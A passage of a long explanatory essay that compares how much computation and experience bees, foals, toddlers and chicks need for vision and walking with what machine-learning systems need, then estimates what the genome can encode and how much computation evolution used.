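The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah developed this last point in a comment on the post, arguing that a model trained for one task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth, for example. The size of this effect is unknown but could be large. If only 1% of the mushroom bodies' computation went into choosing a picture, the 700-fold ratio would shrink to seven.

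Shah also suspected that bees could handle very different kinds of image, such as stylised drawings, on which the model would probably fail. Shor found this plausible, since other experiments had shown that bees classify abstract shapes well. Shah's third objection was that a bee sometimes wants to do something else. It might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time. The bee should then be compared with a more accurate network, which would probably need more compute.

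Shah proposed replacing the factor of 1,000 with about 20, his guess at how many times less computation a transformative model would need than a human brain. He expected such a model to need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so it could not save as much computation by specialising as an image classifier can. The smaller factor led him to a median of about 2045, the same year that Shor had recommended. Shah's reason for a smaller factor is a good one, but he did not derive 20 from the bee data, which give no reason to prefer it to 5 or 100. Its match with the 20-fold ratio from the direct count above is a coincidence.

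### Better classifiers and closer looks

Few-shot classifiers have improved since, mostly through more prior training. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) first trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without labels, and then on few-shot tasks. It scored 84.3% on the test where the earlier model had scored 72.8%. With five examples per category, a smaller network of the same type scored 92.5% with the ImageNet training and 59.8% without it.

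Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test categories very likely appeared in the ImageNet photographs, so these networks may not have been learning entirely new categories. They argue that this does not matter to someone who just needs a classifier quickly, but it complicates a comparison with bees because it makes the machine's prior knowledge as hard to determine as the animal's. Progress on a broader test, Meta-Dataset, has been slower. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard *few shot image classification on meta dataset* lists a best score of 85.27% from March 2024, only half a percentage point above what Hu and colleagues had reached two years earlier.

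The extra accuracy also requires more computation. The 84.3% network is a ViT-base, which uses roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to process one picture of its usual input size, more than Shor's estimate of the computation in a bee's entire choice.

Newer research on bumblebees suggests that bees may be capable of more than they showed in the maze. In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025), MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues trained bumblebees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. Honeybees had failed at this when they had to choose from a fixed distance. The bumblebees could fly as close as they liked, and they got sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. After 70 choices, they were right at least 92% of the time. The species, the distance and the penalty all differed from the honeybee studies, so we can't attribute the improvement to distance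 alone.

High-speed video showed that the bumblebees' first approach was no better than chance. They then slowed down a few centimetres from a pattern and scanned part of it, usually the lower half, for about 1.5 seconds before landing or moving on. When MaBouDi and colleagues showed them only the top halves, the bees could not tell the patterns apart. Four inspections of this length would take six seconds, close to the five that Shor guessed for a choice.

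A simulation shows why this movement could help. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025), MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues modeled the bee's visual system taking five glimpses in a row as it moves across a pattern. Fifty simulated neurons pass the combined result to the part that learns. The model told the two signs apart at least 96% of the time when it scanned the lower half or one corner, but only 60% when it stayed still. A version with 36 of these neurons told human faces apart at a rate above chance. The model failed on patterns with differently angled stripes in each quarter, which real bees can learn. The journal eLife cautioned in its assessment that the tests did not fully establish which features were necessary, so the model may not be the simplest circuit that works, or the most realistic.

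If real bees work in a similar way, they need fewer neurons because they move their eyes to the most useful part of a scene. Shor leaves this out of the comparison by treating what the bee sees as one small, blurred picture, like those the classifier receives. A machine that copied the bee's method would need less computation for vision, but it would also have to fly to scan the scene as a bee does.

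Comparing an animal and a machine on one task can set an upper limit on the computation that task requires. About 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture is enough to sort small photographs roughly as accurately as Zhang's bees did, however much computation a bee's brain performs. The comparison does not give a general ratio of brain to computer computation, because that ratio depends on the task. A brain uses quadrillions of times as much computation as a computer for human arithmetic, but at most hundreds of times as much for these pictures if Shor's estimate for the bee is right. Estimating what a whole bee requires would take a machine that can also fly and navigate.

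## Foals, chicks and human infants: what is inborn and what takes practice

The honeybees in Zhang's maze could already fly, land and find their way home before their training started. Zador and colleagues think most animals similarly have most of the skills they need at birth, or can acquire them quickly from limited experience. Robot engineers have to supply inborn skills in some other way, such as careful design or a great deal of training, but a skill that animals learn quickly suggests that they have a better way of learning, which a machine might copy.

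It is hard to tell whether a skill is inborn or learned, because young animals mature while they practise. A baby who takes her first steps at twelve months has spent a year growing stronger and forming new brain connections, but also kicking, rolling over and pulling herself up on furniture.

### Counting from conception

Hoofed animals walk within hours of birth, rodents and small carnivores take days or weeks, and people take about a year. In *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans and other mammals*, Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009) compared 24 species from 11 orders of mammals. The species included aardvarks, camels, guinea pigs, hippos and chimpanzees, according to Live Science's *Study Reveals Why Infants Can't Walk*. Adult brain mass accounted for 94% of the variance in the time from conception to walking.

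Leg anatomy accounted for another 3.8%. *Impact of Carnivory on Human Development and Evolution* reports that species that can stand with the whole hind foot flat on the ground, such as humans and rats, start walking later than those that cannot, such as horses, though nobody knows exactly why.

The table gives four examples. The walking ages for rats and cats come from *Gait Transitions in Human Infants*, and the brain weights and lengths of pregnancy are rounded textbook figures.

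| Animal | Adult brain | Birth to walking | Conception to walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 2 g | about 14 days | about 36 days |
| Cat | 30 g | 31 to 44 days | about 100 days |
| Horse | 600 g | hours | about 340 days |
| Human | 1,350 g | about 12 months | about 630 days |

A baby takes thousands of times as long as a foal to start walking after birth, but less than twice as long if the time is counted from conception. The human brain also grows to more than twice the weight of a horse's.

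Hoofed animals are ready to walk at birth because they stay in the womb longer. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* points out that the brains of sheep and elk do not develop faster overall, and their circuits for walking do not form early. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) describes research on the timing of 271 events in brain development, such as the growth of nerve fibres, across 18 mammals. The events come in much the same order in every species, but birth falls at very different points in the sequence. Human birth comes relatively late, so an unusually immature brain does not explain why babies are helpless.

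A foal takes its first steps on schedule without ever having walked, so practice at walking can't set the schedule. The regression predicts when an animal will start to walk, but not how well it will walk a month later. Large brains also go with large bodies and long childhoods, so brain mass may just reflect how slowly a species grows. Because the walking times range from about a month to nearly two years, a model could explain 94% of the variance and still be off by weeks for a particular species.

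### Circuits, reflexes and springy legs

Much of what a newborn needs for walking is in its spinal cord. Circuits of neurons there, called central pattern generators, produce the rhythmic bursts of activity that move the limbs, without receiving a rhythmic signal. Ramdya and Ijspeert (2023), in *The neuromechanics of animal locomotion*, explain that a fairly small number of neurons run down from the brain to switch these circuits on and adjust them.

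A mouse's spinal cord has about a million neurons, roughly a seventieth as many as its brain. A cord that size performs 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s by the synapse-counting rule, with firing rates of 0.1 to 1 per second. That is more than the 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s that a small walking controller uses, although the cord also handles touch, pain and the internal organs.

The best evidence that the rhythm is inborn comes from kittens described in *Gait Transitions in Human Infants*. Researchers cut the kittens' spinal cords at 6 to 17 days of age, at least two weeks before kittens normally walk even clumsily. The animals could still walk, trot and gallop. They had had hardly any practice, and their brains could not have been directing their hind legs.

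Newborn rats also have the stepping pattern before they can walk. They make coordinated steps when an experimenter holds them up by the tail on a moving treadmill, and chemical stimulation makes them step with their legs hanging in the air. Alternating steps appear by about the fifth day and galloping by the tenth, but independent walking does not begin until about the fourteenth. The delay therefore seems to come from something other than the stepping pattern, presumably a lack of strength and balance.

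Human newborns also step when held upright with their feet touching a surface. The steps are irregular and usually disappear within a few weeks, probably because the babies' legs become too heavy for their muscles, not because the circuit has shut down. In the 1980s the psychologist Esther Thelen found that babies who had stopped stepping began again when she lowered their legs into water, which took the weight off them. Science News' *Two feet or four, software is the same* reports research by Lacquaniti and colleagues suggesting that people and other walking animals may share the same basic spinal system.

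Reflexes correct movement. Sensory neurons in the limbs connect to motor neurons directly or through a few other neurons, so a leg can react to a stumble before the brain does. A chain of reflexes can also produce a rhythm by itself if each movement triggers the next.

The body's mechanics also provide some of the control. Ramdya and Ijspeert describe recordings from fast-running cockroaches in which the signals to the muscles were the same on flat and very uneven ground. This suggests that the insects' springy legs absorbed the bumps and that the insects were not correcting each step. The six-legged robot RHex uses the same principle. The stiffness of its legs is carefully tuned, so it can cross rough ground with only a simple clock to turn them. A robot with stiffer legs would need more computation to do the same.

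Even the abilities an animal is born with may depend partly on movement before birth. Human fetuses begin moving by about the eighth week of pregnancy, and later kick, turn and suck their thumbs. Such movements help build the body, because when researchers paralyse chick embryos, the joints do not form properly. They may also help wire the nervous system, since each twitch produces a sensation that the spinal cord can match to the muscle that caused it. A foal has most of a year in the womb to make these movements, so some of what it can do at birth may be the result of practice, though not practice at standing or walking.

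### Two million steps

Human walking needs far more practice after birth. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) filmed infants playing freely and counted their steps and falls. *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the study included 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months, each in a playroom with a caregiver. Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. In an hour they covered about 700 metres, although they were moving for only about a third of the time.

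Infants fall less as they gain experience. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014) report in *The Costs and Benefits of Development* that 12-month-olds who had just started walking took 1,456 steps and fell 32 times an hour, or once every 45 steps. The average for all 12- to 19-month-olds in the group works out to one fall every 139 steps. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* found the same trend in home videos.

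Experienced crawlers fall 17 times an hour, and new walkers of the same age fall nearly twice as often. But new walkers also move about more, and the difference disappears when Adolph and colleagues adjust for this. A baby who switches from crawling to walking can therefore go further and faster without falling more often over a given distance.

We can estimate the steps in a toddler's first six months of walking by assuming that the toddler is awake for 12 hours a day and as active as in the playroom for half of them. Jarrett's figure of 14,000 steps and 100 falls a day uses the same assumption. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day, close to what new walkers would take in six hours at 1,456 steps an hour.

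9,000 steps × 180 days ≈ 1.6 million steps

14,000 steps × 180 days ≈ 2.5 million steps

100 falls × 180 days = 18,000 falls

Children probably walk more in a playroom than at home, where they spend time in high chairs. *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences* (Franchak, Rousey and Wang, 2026) provides a rough check on the figure of 14,000 steps a day. It used motion sensors in infants' leggings to record them at home for an average of six usable hours per session. Infants who could walk were upright for 35% of their waking time, or about 4.2 hours of a 12-hour day. In the playroom, infants took about 120 steps a minute while moving, so 14,000 steps would take just under two hours. They would have to walk for a little less than half of their upright time, which seems possible but high, since "upright" included kneeling and standing still.

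Two million steps at that pace take about 280 hours. ANYmal had 819 hours of simulated practice, so by this measure the baby needed about a third as much. The baby also learned to walk on two legs, in a body that was changing size, often while carrying toys. But the comparison doesn't show that babies learn more from each step, because the robot's network started with random weights, while the baby already had spinal circuits and a year of other experience.

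Some of what infants learn is narrow. Weeks of learning about slopes as a crawler did not transfer to walking. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that experienced 12-month-old crawlers can tell a safe slope from a risky one to within 2 degrees. New walkers of the same age stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. When researchers put new walkers at the top of a steep slope on their hands and knees, about half the time they stood up, walked over the edge and fell. Since the crawlers and new walkers were the same age, maturation is unlikely to explain the difference.

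Falls seem to have little effect on infants. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) say in *Walking and falling* that infants go back to playing within two seconds of a fall and do not avoid the place where it happened. Infants are short, light and slow, so a fall involves about one-eighteenth of the energy it would at adult size and speed.

To test whether this helps learning, Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot on paths that 15-month-olds had walked during play. They ran each combination of five training paths, five penalties for falling and five test paths 100 times, for 12,500 simulations in total. The robot walked furthest and best when falling carried no penalty, and the benefit was greatest on paths it had not trained on. The robot could already walk slowly before training, and training adjusted the settings of its existing walking program, so the experiment is closer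 to a baby improving its gait than to one taking its first steps.

### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can control almost everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a human baby. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that rats, pigeons and monkeys need a parent, which becomes part of what they see. Chicks can feed themselves and move about on their first day. They can also run almost as well as adults, according to *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy*, so researchers can use their movements to test what they recognise.

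In these experiments, chicks hatch in darkness and move straight into separate white chambers with a screen at each end. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes one version of the set-up. The only object a chick sees is a virtual one that turns continuously on one of the screens. Even the food is loose grain, which doesn't form a solid object. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and try to stay near it. The researchers later show the object from new angles on one screen and a different object on the other, and cameras record which one the chick approaches.

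Newborn chicks can recognise an object from new angles after seeing it from only a limited range. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this "one-shot" learning and contrasts it with the thousands to millions of labelled pictures that machines typically need.

That comparison counts objects for the chick but pictures for the machine. In the version with the turning object, each rotation took six seconds, so the chick could see 600 an hour. A week of this would be about 100,000 rotations, though the chick would sleep through some of them. The chick needs little variety and no labels, but it gets many views of the same object.

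Machines compare much better with newborn animals than is usually suggested when both get the same kind of input. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) trained vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network, on views like those available to a chick in its chamber. The training used no labels. Instead, the networks learned to represent images close together in time in similar ways, since such images usually show the same thing from slightly different angles. They could then recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, which used data from 35 chicks, reached a similar conclusion.

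These results suggest that a chick could learn to recognise an object without inborn knowledge of what objects look like. They do not show that chicks lack this knowledge or that they learn the way the networks do. The networks also did not have to steer a body towards anything.

Changing what the chicks see is a more direct test of what they need to learn. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* describes three experiments in which some chicks grew up with a virtual object that had surfaces and others with a line drawing. The chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings. The type of object should not have mattered if the ability were complete at hatching or appeared through maturation alone.

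### From the grasp reflex to a precise grip

Human hands start with less useful inborn behaviour than legs do. A newborn's fingers close around anything that presses on its palm, but this reflex does not depend on what the object is, and it fades over the first four to six months. Babies begin to reach for and grasp objects at around four months, at first with the whole hand. Most can pick up something small between thumb and forefinger by about their first birthday.

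Experiments on monkeys show that maturation and practice both contribute. Lawrence and Hopkins (1976) cut the main nerve pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord in infant monkeys. The animals learned to walk, climb and grab food, but never learned to move their fingers separately. A precise grip depends on connections that are still developing after birth, and practice did not make up for their loss.

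Held and Bauer (1967) tested the role of experience by raising infant monkeys so that they could not see their own arms. When the monkeys first saw one of their hands, after about five weeks, they reached poorly, but they improved over the following weeks. The monkeys had been free to mature, so their poor reaching came from a lack of practice in matching what they saw to what they felt.

Holding an object also depends on touch. When researchers numb adults' fingertips, the adults squeeze objects too hard or let them slip, even though they can still see them. Normally, sensors in the skin detect the start of a slip, and the grip tightens within about a tenth of a second. Children take several years to match their grip to an object's weight and slipperiness as well as adults do.

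Human infants get a lot of practice handling objects. Franchak and colleagues cite home observations in which infants were touching objects for 60% of the day, which comes to about 2,600 hours over a year of 12-hour days. Much of this is mouthing and banging rather than skilled handling, but babies still learn from it how objects feel and move. Learning to walk adds to this practice. According to Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 13-month-olds who can walk carry things 43 times an hour, compared with 6 times for those who still crawl.

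### Preventing practice and comparing twins

The most direct way to test whether a skill needs practice is to prevent the practice. Carmichael (1926) raised salamanders under an anaesthetic that stopped them from moving but let them grow. When he put them in fresh water, they were swimming normally within about half an hour, although untreated salamanders of the same age had been swimming for days. Salamanders evidently develop the ability to swim without practice.

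Researchers could not deprive a child of movement practice, but some customs restrict it. Dennis and Dennis (1940) compared Hopi infants who had spent much of their early months bound to a cradleboard with others who had not. Both groups walked at about 15 months. However, the cradled infants had time off the board, and more of it as they grew, so the comparison shows only that they could miss some early practice without a delay in walking. Extra practice may lead to earlier walking. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda mention cultures in which caregivers give babies standing and stepping exercises, and babies who get such exercise tend to walk somewhat earlier.

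Genetic studies suggest that inheritance affects when infants start to walk, but they don't settle how much of walking is inborn. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking* (Gui, Hollowell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 2,274 pairs of twins in England and Wales that estimated the heritability of walking age at 84%. In the paper's own data on 70,560 infants, common genetic variants accounted for 24% of the variation.

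But heritability concerns the differences between children, not how any one child comes to walk. If every child practised for the same amount of time, genes could explain nearly all the variation in walking age even if no child could walk without practice. The figures suggest that ordinary differences in upbringing have a modest effect on when children in these countries start walking, but they are little help in estimating how much practice walking takes.

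The evidence therefore supports what Zador and colleagues say about inborn skills better than what they say about quick learning. Foals stand within an hour of birth, and kittens' spinal cords can produce a gallop before the kittens can walk. When animals clearly do learn, they often need a lot of experience, such as a toddler's two million steps. The chick is the best example of quick learning, but a standard network also learned from similar input.

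Babies may also learn a good deal before they appear to practise anything. Cusack and colleagues propose that the helpless months are a form of pretraining, in which babies learn about the world by watching and listening, and that this makes later skills such as walking quicker to learn. They estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or 1.3 million in a year. In support, they cite simulated agents that adapted more easily to many movement tasks if they had first learned by watching. But they acknowledge that macaques are a difficulty for the proposal, because macaques are helpless for a much shorter time and yet their brains seem to represent what they see in a similar way to ours.

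If Cusack and colleagues are right, a count of a toddler's steps leaves out most of a year of relevant experience. It also leaves out earlier movement, such as the alternating kicks of young babies, which Thelen described as a forerunner of walking. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* points out that nobody knows how much of this practice a baby needs before it can walk.

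## The genome: how much skill evolution can pass on, and what finding it cost

Whatever a foal can do before it has practised walking comes from its genome or from its time in the womb. The genomic bottleneck limits how much can come from the genome, and a few numbers are enough to estimate that limit.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

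3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. A full wiring list would have to give, for every synapse, which of 10¹¹ neurons it connects to. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, as Zador calculates:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to a million. *Lost in translation* conservatively estimates one bit per synapse, which still comes to 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

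Erdil makes the same comparison with different figures. He puts the genome at 400 megabytes, about half the correct size, which would be right only if a base pair took one bit. His 100 terabytes for the brain is correct for the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, but it leaves out which neurons the synapses connect. He also says that a person's genome compresses to 4 megabytes because people's DNA is so similar. This is plausible, since a person differs from a reference genome at roughly 4 million places, but it isn't a limit on inborn skill, because the instructions for building a spinal cord are in the DNA that everyone shares. Correcting the 400 megabytes reduces Erdil's gap from a factor of 250,000 to about 130,000, so his argument still holds.

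The gap is much narrower for small brains. The table shows the results of Zador's method for the animals from earlier sections and for the roundworm *C. elegans*. The honeybee's genome size is a rounded textbook figure.

| Animal | Genome (bits) | Synapses | Bits to name a target | Wiring list ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2 × 10⁸ | 7,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Honeybee | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 20 | 40 |
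| Mouse | 6 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ to 7 × 10¹¹ | 26 | 300 to 3,000 |
| Human | 6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 37 | 600,000 |

The worm's genome could hold its whole wiring list thousands of times, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. For the other animals, the real gap is wider than the table shows, because the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

A genome can still wire a large brain by using short rules, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size. The limit therefore applies to irregular detail, not to the number of connections or directly to the amount of skill. A walking controller with 300,000 weights, like the earlier example, takes up about 5 million bits at 16 bits per weight, less than a thousandth of a mammal's genome. A foal could in principle inherit such a controller weight by weight, but not a fully trained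 cortex.

### Inborn skill or an inborn way of learning

Zador argues that animals do not learn most of their behaviour from scratch, and one reason he gives is that they have too little time. He cites a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. To get as many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. Children get far more experience without labels, but some animals have hardly any experience before they need a skill. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea.

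His best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they cannot have learned the design from their foster mothers.

Zador also explains why natural selection would favor inborn skill. If two species end up equally good, one that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth would outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, because more of its young survive the month and it can reproduce sooner. Learning is the better strategy when it leads to better final performance or when the world changes faster than the species can evolve. For example, an animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is.

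Erdil instead concludes from the same arithmetic that, since the genome has no room for the brain's weights, it can specify only the brain's general architecture, its learning procedure and some basic instincts. On this view, most of what the brain knows comes from lifetime learning.

Like Erdil, Zador says that the genome contains wiring rules rather than individual connections, and he expects inborn structure and learning to work together. Young rats have brain cells that respond to particular places the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map those cells form depends on the surroundings. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn to recognize individuals. Erdil could accept all of this, but he and Zador disagree about how much skill is present before learning starts.

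Erdil's inference has a gap, because a genome too small to hold all of a brain's weights may still hold the ones that matter for a particular skill, as the walking controller shows. Nobody has counted behaviours to establish that "most" are inborn, which is a weakness in Zador's argument.

Zador's view predicts that an animal's first attempts will already be good, whereas Erdil's predicts that they will be poor but improve quickly, and that animals with the same genes will end up with different skills after different experience. Carmichael's salamanders, which swam normally without earlier practice, fit Zador's prediction, while toddlers who walk off the edge of a steep slope fit Erdil's. On the evidence so far, Zador seems right about the basic patterns of locomotion, and Erdil's view fits better where an animal has to judge what its own changing body can do.

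### Growing a large network from a small one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested in software whether a short genome can produce a skilled network. They used a small neural network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, which stands for the chemical markers on a real neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network's weights.

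The search for a good genome alternated between training the two networks. The large network trained on its task for a while, and the small one then learned to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network then restarted from this imperfect copy. A test on handwritten digits repeated this cycle 500 times.

The large network for digits has 636,010 adjustable numbers, and one of the small networks has 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Using the weights this small network generated, the large network recognised 94% of digits with no further training, compared with 10% by chance. Shuffling the weights reduced the score to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not just their range of values.

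| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | up to about 3,500-fold | nearly the trained level | (reference) |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | near the trained level | (reference) |

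All the training behind these scores took place before the test, during the network's "evolution" instead of its "lifetime". The 500 rounds for digits used 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the training set. That is about four times the 20 or so passes used in ordinary training, not counting the small network's own training.

HalfCheetah, the only task here that involves controlling a body, also had the lowest compression, possibly because its controllers are usually small already. Performance fell only modestly at higher compression. After ordinary training, the cheetah often tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. The compressed controllers made it run normally. Shuvaev and colleagues think that compression discourages strategies that exploit quirks of the task. When they raised the simulated gravity by 50%, both kinds of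 controller did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, while the others took much longer.

A genome from one picture task did not always help with another. A genome from the digit task made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower than starting from random weights, but one from the photograph task cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes to one. Copying all the original weights gave the same benefit, but the genome had 92 times fewer numbers. The benefit came from the network's early layers, which detect general features such as edges. When only the first layer was passed on, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes with the compressed version, compared with 4.8 with a direct copy. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

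Compression started the photograph network further along the same learning curve, but the network then improved at the usual rate. The experiments therefore support Zador's claim that a small genome can supply skill at birth, but provide little evidence about whether evolution could find a better way of learning.

A list of the mouse brain's connections is 300 to 3,000 times too long to fit in its genome, and the digit and video-game networks reached compression in that range. A human brain would need 600,000-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the minimum size of the genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress further, but results on simple picture and game tasks are weak evidence about a whole brain. Their method also feeds learned weights back into the genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.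 Evolution has to find the same information without that shortcut, and presumably needs many more trials.

### Evolving bodies that learn faster

A genome can also make a skill easier to learn by building a better body. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated creatures made of a round head and up to ten jointed limbs. Each run began with 576 different bodies. Each body had its own neural network, which started from random weights and trained by reinforcement learning for 5 million steps. A creature's fitness was its average reward at the end of training.

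The program then repeatedly picked four creatures at random, copied the body of the fittest and changed the copy slightly, for example by adding a pair of limbs or altering a joint. The offspring inherited the body but none of the learning, so it had to train a controller from scratch. The program removed the oldest creature each time to keep the population size constant. A run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

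Over those ten generations, the training needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half on average, even though the contests rewarded only final performance and not speed of learning. In one lineage that evolved on flat ground, a creature from the eighth generation matched its first-generation ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time and ended up performing twice as well.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that both improved because the bodies became more stable and used less energy. A stable body leaves less for the controller to work out, as RHex's springy legs did. More efficient bodies learned faster within each generation, but this correlation does not show that efficiency was the cause. The result is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which descendants acquire skills earlier in life than their ancestors did, without inheriting what those ancestors learned.

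Harder environments produced more adaptable bodies. Creatures that had evolved to push a box over rough terrain learned seven of eight new tasks better than those that had evolved on flat ground, and the difference was larger with only a fifth as much training.

*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports a related trend in simulated robots. Over 30 generations, their bodies evolved mostly towards big ones with a few long limbs, and the speed they gained by learning to walk grew steadily. These bigger gains don't necessarily mean that the robots learned faster, and may partly reflect the higher speeds those bodies could reach.

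Describing a body takes very little information. Gupta and colleagues estimate that their design space contains about 10¹⁸ bodies with fewer than ten limbs, so picking out one of them takes about 60 bits. The genomic bottleneck is no obstacle to passing on an advantage like that. Finding it was expensive, though:

4,000 bodies × 5 million steps = 20 billion steps

This is about 136 times as many steps as ANYmal's training took. Halving the learning time saves at most 2.5 million steps per controller, so at least 8,000 controllers would have to train in the better body to save as many steps as the search used. Natural selection reaches that scale because every descendant inherits the body. A robot manufacturer might too, if it had to train new controllers often enough.

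### The computation behind evolution's search

Evolution searched for much longer, and with many more animals. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation nervous systems have performed since they first appeared, as one possible guide to the compute needed to train a transformative AI model. She starts about 600 million years ago, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶. She uses a nematode, a tiny roundworm, as the typical animal. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and each one, with some 7,500 synapses, might perform 10⁴ FLOP/s.

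10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes, and people did not exist for nearly all of this period.

The figure therefore hardly depends on which animal one wants to reproduce. Five-sixths of the computation had already taken place when placental mammals arose about 100 million years ago, so the estimate for a mouse is almost the same as for a person. This makes it a poor measure of how much harder human intelligence is than animal movement.

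Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier based an estimate on neuron counts. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each and add a factor of ten for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail matters, so simulating a billion years of activity takes between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Their published range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ looks lower because it is the speed, in FLOP/s, needed to finish the simulation in one year. Its low end also seems to be an error, since their inputs give 10³⁴.

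Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, start from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. Converting energy to computation at the human body's rate gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and the brain's rate gives 6 × 10⁴⁰. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement supports that figure less than it seems to, because the result must depend on counting only a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. All of it would give around 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's rate.

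### Why engineers might need less, or more

Engineers would not have to repeat most of this search. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution also had to produce the chemistry that powers cells, that mutations kept recurring even though they had always been lethal, and that much of the selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites. Cotra adds that the size of a wild population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, and that which of them reproduce is often a matter of luck. A designer could use fewer animals and test them more directly.

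Nobody knows how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom suggest 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The highest figure is far beyond any computer. A single graphics card can handle the lowest, which is about seven times the computation used to train ANYmal's walking controller.

Existing systems suggest that skills can be developed with far less compute than evolution used. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP, which evolution used in a hundredth of a second at Cotra's rate. She argues that if machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Training ANYmal took as much compute as evolution used in about a ten-billionth of a second. In both cases people supplied much that evolution had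 to produce, including ANYmal's body and reward formula.

Cotra also considers a search that would take much less compute, through models with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the genome. Her median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She doubts that anyone could quickly design such a model, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations a second, compared with roughly 1 to 100 per step in ordinary networks. Shuvaev and colleagues' small networks are compact in this way, but they learned from the weights of a large network during its training, so their compactness did not reduce the compute needed for the search.

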